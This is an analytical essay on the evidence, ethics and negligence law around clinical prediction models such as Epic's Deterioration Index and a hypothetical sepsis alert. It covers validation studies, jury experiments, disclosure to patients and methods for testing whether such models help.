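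Staff knew this was weak evidence. Mark Pierce, a physician at Parkview Health in Indiana, told STAT that nobody yet had enough cases for a statistically valid test, and that in such times hospitals had to "err on the side of patient care". Parkview looked at nearly 100 cases and found that 75% of patients scoring between 38 and 55 later went to intensive care. Epic repeated the 75% figure when it promoted the index. At the University of Michigan, however, Karandeep Singh's team found that scores in the middle of the range helped little. In the team's full study of 392 patients, *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), risk reached 74% only among patients who scored at least 68.8. The two hospitals counted slightly different outcomes, but the gap is too large for either to have safely used the other's cut-off.

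The hospitals' responses to high scores were mostly easy to defend. There was no effective drug for Covid-19 yet, so when a patient scored high, staff watched them more closely, made sure a bed and a ventilator were ready, or considered moving them to a larger hospital. If the score was wrong, the extra attention usually did the patient little harm.

*In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* (Reuter, 2021) describes how Michigan expected three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It planned a field hospital in an indoor running track and considered using low scores on the index to choose whom to send there. The team found a score below which 90% of patients wouldn't need intensive care, but Singh and his colleagues decided that this wasn't good enough. One in ten of the patients they sent would have become critically ill in a building meant for stable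 patients. Scoring below the high cut-off didn't show that a patient was safe either, since only 39% of those who deteriorated had ever reached it.

Singh said the team would have reconsidered if patients had far outnumbered beds, which they never did. That is reasonable, because a full hospital would have had to move someone, and it would have needed to know only that patients with low scores were safer to move than the others, not that moving them was safe.

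Some hospitals declined to use such models. Duke Health's Erich Huang told Reuters that a model suited to one month's conditions might not suit the next month's. Physicians writing in Undark (2021) objected that Epic had released the index widely without independent validation and wouldn't let doctors examine the data behind it. Declining was reasonable for any hospital with enough staff to watch all its Covid-19 patients closely, because a high score would have changed little.

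The index worked fairly well on Covid-19 patients in Michigan. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, found an AUC of 0.80 in 607 of them, slightly higher than in other patients, although the share who deteriorated had risen from 4% to 24%. But Patel and colleagues include another group of 500 Covid-19 patients with an AUC of only 0.63. A test in Michigan also could not cover everyone. Singh's team found no difference in scores by race or sex, but Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, later found that the index did worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients in Minnesota.

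The index may not have been "the best thing we've got right now", as Singh called it in April 2020. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared it with the National Early Warning Score, which is free and simple enough to work out without a computer. Across 362,926 hospital stays, the simple score had an AUC of 0.83 and the index 0.81. At the cut-offs for high risk, the simple score typically gave eight hours' warning and the index gave one hour. Hospitals couldn't have known this in 2020, but those with the simple score available could have calculated both and compared them.

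Later studies found better outcomes when the index was paired with a plan for responding to it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients just above and just below the score that triggered an alert to doctors and nurses. Emergencies such as a move to intensive care were 10.4 percentage points less common with the alert, though the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the index began to summon rapid response teams automatically. Other changes between the two periods may also have helped, and one of the senior researchers credited "the partnership around the algorithm" instead of the algorithm.

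### What should patients be told?

Most of the 26 hospitals that answered Reuter's survey in 2021 did not tell patients when a model played a part in their care. According to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, opponents of mandatory explanations argue that informed consent has never required patients to understand how a treatment or test works, only what its risks and benefits are. The paper adds that doctors often treat illnesses whose cause is unknown, and that nobody thinks this makes consent impossible.

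This is a good argument against having to explain how a model works, but it doesn't justify silence about how well the model works. If consent depends on risks and benefits, a patient has an interest in knowing that nobody knows how often the advice is wrong. The same paper cites evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones, so an unknown error rate may well be what patients would most want to hear about.

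Doctors can't mention every uncertainty, and patients differ in how much detail they want. A sensible test is whether the information could change the patient's decision. It couldn't sensibly change a decision to take blood for cultures, and a confused patient with falling blood pressure needs treatment before a conversation. But if the woman on dialysis is alert and has a threshold of 20%, she should accept antibiotics if her risk is 30% and refuse them if it is 12%. Her doctor could tell her that a computer has flagged a possible infection, that it may be less accurate for people on dialysis, and that the drug carries its own risks. A Michigan patient about to move to the field hospital because of a low score would likewise have had good reason to want to know that one in ten such patients later needed intensive care. (What the law obliges doctors to disclose is a separate question.)

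### When is ignorance blameworthy?

If the alert is wrong and the woman comes to harm, her doctor may say that nobody could have known, which is sometimes a good excuse. Mishra describes a common view among philosophers that people are to blame for harm they caused in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance, usually because they failed to find something out earlier. A doctor who can't cure a disease because they didn't pay attention in medical school has done something wrong, unlike a doctor who can't cure it because no cure exists.

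It is harder to say what makes the earlier failure blameworthy. On one view, people are to blame only if they knew at some point that they were doing wrong. That would excuse almost everyone, since few doctors skip a training session believing that a patient will suffer as a result. Mishra discusses two less lenient views: ignorance is blameworthy if it comes from a vice such as laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity, or if the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm. He adds that a doctor deserves less blame if finding out would have taken skills that doctors don't normally have, such as judging a machine-learning study.

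Under these ideas, several parties can share the blame for an unknown error rate. A doctor on a night shift can't run a validation study and isn't to blame if none exists, but may be to blame for ignoring a note beside the alert saying that nobody has tested it on dialysis patients. The committee that bought the alert has less excuse, because it had months to ask for test results and staff who could understand them. A vendor that tested the alert on dialysis patients and withheld the results can't claim ignorance.

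A doctor who knows that the error rate is unknown also has no excuse for ignoring that uncertainty. If they treat the published 30% as certain for the woman on dialysis, their mistake is overconfidence rather than a lack of data. They could have considered how low the true figure might be, looked for other signs of infection or ordered a test.

An excuse for not knowing how well a tool works can also stop being valid once there has been time to find out. In April 2020 nobody could have had good evidence about the Deterioration Index in Covid-19 patients, and Parkview and Michigan began to collect some within weeks. A year later more than 100 hospitals were using the index, but Reuter found that Michigan's was still the only published study of it. By then, if a hospital had used the index on hundreds of Covid-19 patients and still didn't know how well it worked for them, that was largely because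 the hospital hadn't compared the scores with what happened to those patients.

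## What does negligence law expect of a clinician who relies on such a model?

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured her. A breach is a failure to take reasonable care, given what a doctor could have known at the time, so a bad outcome doesn't prove one. If the woman on dialysis sues over her reaction to an antibiotic she didn't need, the court has to decide whether a competent doctor could reasonably have given her the drug on the evidence available that night. That evidence included the output of a model that nobody had tested on patients like her.

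### The English tests

Under the main English test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a patient suffered serious injuries during electroconvulsive therapy after staff had neither given him a relaxant drug nor held him down. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether either precaution was necessary, and the hospital won.

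*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) allows judges to check that opinion. In that case, a child died after hospital staff did not insert a breathing tube. The hospital won again, but the House of Lords held that expert opinion must have a logical basis, and that experts must have weighed the risks and benefits of the practice they defend. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on harm from AI in July 2026. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) lists "Bolam still applies" among its main points.

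A doctor who gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert could probably find colleagues to support the decision, because untreated sepsis is dangerous. A hospital that stopped its hourly checks on unflagged patients would be in a weaker position. If it had never tested the alert on its own wards, its experts might struggle to give a logical reason for thinking those patients were safe.

### Is there a duty to follow the more accurate model?

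*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that, under English law, a doctor who ignores a model is not negligent just because the model is more accurate than most doctors. A duty to follow the model could arise only if using it were lawful, which requires approval as a medical device and the patient's valid consent.

Even if its use is lawful, a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient. Berz also worries that a rule based on average accuracy would benefit most patients but harm minorities for whom the model works poorly. For example, if doctors had to follow the infection model described earlier because it is 90% accurate overall, many would have to give their dialysis patients worse care.

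Berz thinks a duty to use a model can arise when two further conditions hold: a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the National Health Service (NHS), has endorsed the model, and doctors have enough information about its scope, data and limits to make an informed judgement. A doctor who then declined to use it would need a better reason than general unease about AI, such as that the patient had refused its use or fell outside the conditions it was designed for.

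Berz adds that a doctor can have a duty to follow a particular output only if the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the model produced it. She suggests that heat maps and lists of influential results could meet this condition. But in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did little to help doctors notice deliberately biased models. A court that accepted a heat map as sufficient could therefore impose a duty to follow bad advice. The requirement for information about the model's limits protects patients better, because that information could reveal that nobody has tested the model on people like them.

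According to Berz, a doctor who follows an endorsed model within its stated scope has a good initial defence. The defence weakens if the doctor ignores contrary evidence or the manufacturer's warnings. Berz also thinks it could be negligent to rely on a model that hasn't been validated in the patient's group. The woman's doctor would therefore be at some risk of liability, particularly if a note beside the alert said that nobody had tested it on dialysis patients.

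### What the patient has to be told

English doctors must tell patients about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. The Supreme Court established this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Berz applies the rule to AI, suggesting that if doctors know a model performs worse in a particular group, patients in that group may have a right to be told. If nobody has tested the model in that group and no weakness is known, doctors may have no duty to mention the gap, because abstract uncertainty is not a risk specific to the patient.

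This distinction is awkward because it may require more disclosure from the hospital that has behaved better. A hospital that tests its alert on dialysis patients and finds a problem may have to tell them, while a hospital that never tests it may not have to tell them anything. The distinction is also in some tension with Berz's view that relying on an unvalidated model could be negligent, since a gap in validation serious enough to make reliance unreasonable seems worth mentioning to the patient.

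The woman's case falls between the two situations. Nobody has measured the alert's accuracy for dialysis patients, but her kidney failure and steroids give her doctor specific reasons to expect errors, so her lawyer could argue that the risk was more than abstract.

*Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026), which covers the law in the European Union, takes a stricter view of untested methods. It says doctors may use them but must inform the patient in detail about the risks, including that the method is unfamiliar.

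### Missing records

If the woman sues, she may need to know what the software showed and how her doctor interpreted it. When a party has failed to keep evidence it should have kept, an English court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it resolves some of the resulting uncertainty against that party.

Berz compares two cases. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not carried out compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw the inference the patient wanted from a missing call log that nobody had a duty to keep. Berz concludes that hospitals should record both a model's outputs and how staff weighed them. Otherwise, a defendant that uses a black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it". The EU's AI Act will require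 hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, though many patients sue later than that.

*Keefe* could also matter to a hospital that has never tested its alert, because the missing evidence in *Keefe* was a measurement nobody had taken. But the employer had a legal duty to take it. Unless a court found that hospitals have a similar duty to test software on their own patients, the woman's argument could fail, as the same argument did in *Shawe-Lincoln*.

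### Incentives in the United States

American courts judge a doctor's conduct against the standard of care, which *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026) defines as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. Courts traditionally measured this by customary practice, but in some states they now ask more directly what a reasonable physician would do. Each side usually hires medical experts, and a jury of laypeople decides between them.

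In 2019 Nicholson Price and two colleagues predicted that these rules would discourage doctors from following unusual advice. If customary care protects a doctor from liability, the safest way to use AI is to confirm what the doctor already planned. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises their objection that a model can improve care only when its advice differs from the doctor's plan.

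*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the prediction on 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the doctor's choice harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that choice.

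In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants surveyed in 2023. The table gives the average ratings. A higher number means the doctor seemed more reasonable.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
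|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In 2020, participants rated the same treatment 1.22 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, whether the dose was standard or unusual. Contrary to the prediction, doctors therefore gained no protection by rejecting unusual advice and giving the standard dose. In 2023, the AI's support raised American participants' ratings by only 0.42 points. The overall pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect was about a third of its earlier size. Differences in recruitment and wording may explain some of the drop.

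They also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians rated a doctor who accepted standard advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. Unlike the laypeople, they considered it about equally reasonable to accept standard and unusual advice.

These experiments provide little evidence about a model with unknown operating conditions. Tobia and colleagues told participants that the system had every relevant regulatory approval and didn't suggest that it might be unreliable for this patient. Because every choice led to harm, the AI's advice seemed correct in hindsight whenever a doctor had rejected it. Participants may have judged the doctor partly by the outcome, which a jury isn't supposed to do.

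### When a radiologist disagrees with the AI

A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and others came closer to the problem by telling some mock jurors how often the AI was wrong. Participants considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Each group had five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

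| What participants learned | Brain bleed (652 people) | Lung cancer (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared worst when the AI had found what they missed. Telling people that half of the AI's flags were false helped the radiologists a great deal in the brain bleed case and less in the cancer case. In *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025), Bernstein suggested that many people think of AI as "magic" until they hear that it makes mistakes.

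A doctor who overrules the sepsis alert could likewise tell a jury that seven in ten alerts are false, if the vendor's figures hold on that ward. But if nobody has tested the alert on dialysis patients, the doctor has no error rate to cite for those patients. Having one would have helped the doctor judge the alert and might later have helped to defend that judgement.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same researchers then had 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The experiment can't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of forming an opinion before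 seeing the AI's result.

Looking twice takes time. Fear of lawsuits can also lead doctors to order tests that patients don't need, leaving patients with the cost and anxiety. Baird told Penn State, in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you".

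### What courts have decided

A limited search in late 2026 found no decided case on whether a clinician was negligent in relying on or overruling a medical AI model. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites experts who also know of few legal precedents. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and the rest can take years.

The nearest case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023 and concerned the developer's liability. It followed the death of a patient whose clinic had used software to screen for heart abnormalities. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the developer wasn't liable because its licence left the clinic responsible for interpreting scans. The firm therefore expects developers to reduce their legal risk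 by describing AI as an aid to independent medical judgement. If other courts agree, a vendor could sell an untested alert and use its licence to leave the risk with users who can't test it.

Two American patients are suing after they had strokes following sinus operations in which surgeons used TruDi, a navigation system with AI features. Its owner denies that the AI caused the injuries. In September 2026 a Texas appeal court rejected the manufacturer's attempt to hide parts of some documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The ruling did not address fault, but such documents may show how a company tested its system and what the company knew about it.

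### Clinician, hospital or developer?

Several parties can be liable for the same injury. Clyde & Co notes that in England, NHS trusts that use AI have a non-delegable duty of care, so a trust can't escape its duty to a patient by blaming its supplier. Suing the supplier is harder. Under strict product liability, a patient has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. According to an article on Mondaq, strict liability in the UK covers AI built into a physical product but generally not standalone software. A patient suing the sepsis alert's vendor would therefore probably have to prove negligence.

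In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) that the association would move liability to developers, and to hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. Its proposal would also require developers to carry insurance and disclose performance data. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor the systems. The device makers' trade group opposes any post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

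Each group would like another to bear the cost, but the physicians have the better argument about testing. A vendor that is liable for errors in dialysis patients has a financial reason to test its alert on them or exclude them from the alert's intended use. A doctor who is liable for the same errors can't run that test and can only ignore the alert or order extra investigations. Berz also wants institutions to bear more of the burden of justifying a model's use. She suggests considering no-fault compensation where it is impractical to work out who caused an injury.

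However, protecting doctors completely would go too far. A doctor who sees a red, hot dialysis line and does nothing because the alert did not go off has made a mistake that no vendor could have prevented. The words "as intended" also need careful definition. If the vendor's intended use is "adult inpatients", the association's proposal could protect a doctor who used the alert on the woman and ignored a clear warning that it was untested on dialysis patients.

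### Blameless without good grounds

A doctor can be legally blameless without having good grounds to believe the model's output. If NICE endorsed the sepsis alert for adult inpatients and most hospitals followed it, *Bolam* would probably protect a doctor who did the same. But the endorsement wouldn't make the alert more accurate for the woman on dialysis, and her doctor still couldn't justifiably believe that her risk of sepsis was 30%. *Bolam* can protect two doctors who make opposite decisions about the same patient, if each has the support of a responsible body of opinion.

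A careless doctor can also win because the patient can't prove causation. Suppose, as before, that 40 in every 100 untreated patients with sepsis suffer serious harm and that antibiotics reduce this to 30. If a doctor unreasonably withholds antibiotics and the patient is harmed, the chance that treatment would have prevented the harm is only 10 in 40, or 25%. English law requires the patient to show that treatment would probably have prevented it, so she would lose if these figures were her only evidence.

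A doctor with good reasons for overruling a model can still lose a negligence case. In the lung cancer experiment, 73.1% of participants sided against the radiologist even after learning that half of the scans the AI flags are normal.

The woman's doctor can reduce both problems by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the alert. Berz considers it reasonable to rely on even an inscrutable output if an examination or a laboratory test independently confirms it. If the doctor finds redness around the dialysis line and records both the redness and the reasons for doubting the score, the note would show that the decision to give antibiotics was not based on the vendor's 30%.

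## What evidence would establish where a model works and whether it helps?

Nobody can tell by examining the woman on dialysis how often the sepsis alert is right about patients like her. Finding out takes studies, and different questions need different kinds of study. Hospitals and vendors can run them in sequence, so that the software influences care only after it has passed cheaper and safer tests.

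### Trying to make the model fail

The cheapest studies look for conditions in which the model fails. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), the FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti recommend a precision study, in which testers run the software repeatedly on the same patient, sometimes with different operators or machines. The study measures only how much the output changes, so testers don't need to know whether the patient has the disease. For example, a hospital could split one blood sample between two laboratory analysers and compare the sepsis scores. If only one score triggers the alert, the alert depends partly on the analyser, but two matching scores could still both be wrong. Developers can test the effect of missing data just as cheaply by deleting a blood result from old records and counting how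 many alerts disappear.

Software can look more accurate than it is if it doesn't score difficult cases. Chen and colleagues imagine two phone apps that diagnose skin disease with the same program, except that one rejects more photographs as poor quality. If some of the rejected photographs are clear images of hard cases, that app will appear more accurate. They recommend recalculating the results as if the software had got every rejected case wrong. Suppose the sepsis alert can't score 10 of 50 patients with sepsis because their blood results are late, and it flags 32 of the other 40. The vendor could report a sensitivity of 80% (32 of 40), but in the worst case, with all 10 unscored patients counted as missed, it is 64% (32 of 50).

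Studies also need to report results separately for different equipment and patient groups. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 women's scans from five UK screening services. The software flagged 10.9% of women scanned on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the same manufacturer's older one. This difference would not have been visible in the overall figures, because only about 4% of the scans came from the newer machine.

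Even a study of that size was too small for some groups. The researchers checked whether the software's sensitivity could be more than five percentage points below the first radiologist's. They couldn't rule this out for women from the most deprived areas because there were too few cancers in that group, even though the software's estimated sensitivity there was seven points higher than the radiologist's.

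These tests can justify excluding a scanner or a group of patients, or warning staff about them. But they find only problems that testers think to look for, and they don't show how well the model will perform on the usual mix of patients at another hospital.

### Why test at many hospitals?

External validation at several hospitals shows how much a model's performance varies between them. Suppose researchers test the invented sepsis alert at ten hospitals and find a mean AUC of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.017. The hospitals' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.017, or about 0.77 to 0.83.

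A hospital that is thinking of buying the alert could easily misread that interval as the range to expect on its own wards. It describes only the average across hospitals. The range for one new hospital is the prediction interval, for which Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, give this formula:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\text{SE}^2} = 0.80 \pm 2.31\sqrt{0.05^2+0.017^2} \approx 0.68 \text{ to } 0.92$$

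Here μ̂ is the mean AUC, τ̂ is the standard deviation between hospitals, SE is the standard error of the mean and *k* is the number of hospitals. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution and is larger when there are few hospitals, because the variation between them is then estimated less precisely. The next table changes only the number of hospitals and holds constant the mean, the variation between hospitals and the precision of each hospital's result.

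| Hospitals tested | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74–0.86 | Wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.62–0.98 |
| 10 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.68–0.92 |
| 100 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.70–0.90 |

Results from three hospitals are almost no help in predicting how a model will perform at a fourth. Going from ten hospitals to 100 gives a precise estimate of average performance but barely narrows the prediction interval for a new hospital, because performance differs between hospitals. At that point, researchers would learn more by studying why it differs. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 heart disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside tests. About a third of the drop disappeared once the researchers accounted for the new patients being more alike, which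 made them harder to rank by risk.

The formula assumes that the hospitals' true AUCs follow a normal distribution. Snell and colleagues found in simulations that the distribution was often skewed, and they recommend doing the calculation on the log-odds of the AUC and converting back. For the ten hospitals, that gives a range of about 0.65 to 0.90. The formula also assumes that the new hospital resembles the ones already tested, so results from ten large teaching hospitals may not apply to a small rural one.

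A good set of results from many hospitals is a reason to put a product on a shortlist, but not to start using it.

### Running it in silence

A hospital can find out where it falls within the range by running a silent trial. Kelly and colleagues ran one in 2023 at 12 London screening sites run by two of the services that had supplied older scans. They had chosen the software's cut-offs using scans from about seven years earlier.

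The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new scans. But at the original cut-offs, the software flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Of the first 3,678 women, the software flagged about 440 and the readers about 175. The researchers raised the cut-offs after a few weeks, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Because the trial was silent, none of the extra flags led to an unnecessary recall.

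The trial also exposed problems that no accuracy study would have found. The national screening system couldn't receive the software's results automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the software didn't supply.

A silent trial lets a hospital set a cut-off, estimate the number of alerts and check that the data arrive properly. The London trial included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity. No silent trial can show what staff will do when they see the output.

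### How many patients does a local check need?

Whether a hospital uses past records or a silent trial, the precision of its estimate of sensitivity depends on how many patients with the condition it includes. To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, it needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

patients with sepsis. For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 0.10, that is 3.84 × 0.16/0.01, or about 62.

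| Margin of error | Patients with sepsis | Admissions if 5% have sepsis | Admissions if 1% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 62 | 1,240 | 6,200 |
| ±0.05 | 246 | 4,920 | 24,600 |

At a small hospital with 3,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 5%, the rougher estimate takes five months and the finer one about 20 months. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases for a validation study, which would take this hospital eight to 16 months. Specificity is much quicker to measure because most patients don't have sepsis. The hospital could estimate a specificity of 0.90 to within 0.05 from 139 patients, in under three weeks.

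The rough estimate of sensitivity may be good enough. If specificity is 90%, the earlier thresholds of 10% for treating and 2% for stopping hourly checks mean that staff can reasonably treat flagged patients when sensitivity is above about 21%, and stop hourly checks on the others when it is above about 65%. An estimate of 80% from 62 cases, with a margin of 10 percentage points, is above both figures even at its low end of 70%.

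Evaluating the model for patients like the woman on dialysis is much harder. Suppose 2% of admissions are patients on dialysis and 5% of those have sepsis. The small hospital would need 62,000 admissions to collect 62 cases, which would take more than 20 years. Even if 15% of the dialysis patients had sepsis, it would take nearly seven years.

### When is it worth collecting more data?

Value-of-information analysis compares the decision a hospital would make now with the one it would make if it knew the truth. The first step is to put correct and false alerts on one scale, called net benefit:

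$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{z}{1-z}$$

*N* is the number of patients and *z* is the treatment threshold. At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary treatments cancel out the benefit of treating one patient with sepsis. If the vendor's figures hold, treating everyone the alert flags has a net benefit of 40 − 95/9, or about 29 per 1,000 admissions. If the alert is useless but still flags 135 patients, about 7 of them will have sepsis and 128 won't, so the net benefit is about −7.5, compared with zero for treating nobody.

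Suppose the hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that the vendor is right and a 20% chance that the alert is useless. Using the alert then has an average net benefit of about 22 per 1,000 admissions, so the hospital should use it. If the hospital knew the alert was useless, it would not use it and would avoid a loss of 7.5 per 1,000. Because there is a 20% chance of this, knowing the truth is worth an average of 1.5 per 1,000 admissions, or about 4.5 a year at the small hospital. This is the expected value of perfect information, the most that any study could be worth.

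Now suppose that for dialysis patients the alert is equally likely to be useless or to have the poorer sensitivity of 0.40 and specificity of 0.85. The hospital should not treat these patients on the alert alone, because the average net benefit is slightly negative. Knowing which is true would help treat the equivalent of about 2 extra patients per 1,000 dialysis admissions, a larger gain per patient than in the first case because the decision is closer. But the hospital has only 60 such admissions a year, so it would gain the equivalent of one extra patient treated every eight years. For a vendor with 500 hospitals of this size, a single study could gain the equivalent of about 60 a year across them. It makes far more sense for the vendor to run that study than for each hospital to try.

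In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on data from 500 patients. They assumed that doctors would treat patients more aggressively when the predicted risk was above 2%. Using the model was better than treating everyone aggressively, by 2 per 1,000 patients. To see how far chance might explain this, they drew 10,000 new samples at random from the 500 patients, allowing repeats. Treating everyone aggressively was better in 24% of those samples.

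Averaged over all the samples, the expected loss from choosing wrongly was 0.5 per 1,000 patients. Across the more than 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that loss would equal failing to give the stronger treatment to 400 patients who will die, or giving it unnecessarily to 19,600 who will survive.

No real study provides perfect information. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) shows how to calculate the expected gain from a study of a given size, which a hospital can compare with the study's cost. Sadatsafavi and colleagues' method assumes that the sample represents the patients who will receive care, so a large sample from a hospital with different patients would appear to leave little more to learn.

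### Accurate predictions that do harm

Even perfect knowledge of a model's accuracy wouldn't show that using it helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped.

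An example with invented numbers shows why people might not notice. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and radiotherapy does not affect survival in the slow-growing group.

| | Alive at six months, fast-growing | Alive at six months, slow-growing | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.65 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.75 |

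The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly. Withholding their treatment led to twenty more deaths, which made the prediction come true more often and raised the AUC. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Conversely, the AUC may fall because a model is helping staff successfully treat the patients it identifies as high-risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome.

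The proofs cover a simple case where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. The danger is greatest for models that predict something treatment can change. A program that looks for a cancer already visible on a scan doesn't affect whether the cancer is there. The sepsis alert falls between the two, because early antibiotics can stop an infection from becoming sepsis.

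Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to find out whether access to a model helps. Researchers randomly choose which caregivers get the model, then compare outcomes between the two groups' patients. For the sepsis alert, it would make sense to randomise whole wards, because a nurse who has learned from the alert with one patient may watch the next one differently. A before-and-after comparison would be easier but weaker, because other things may have changed over the same period.

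### The Swedish mammography trial

Few medical AI products have been through a randomised trial. The strongest example is a Swedish trial of mammography software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to Sweden's standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

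| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

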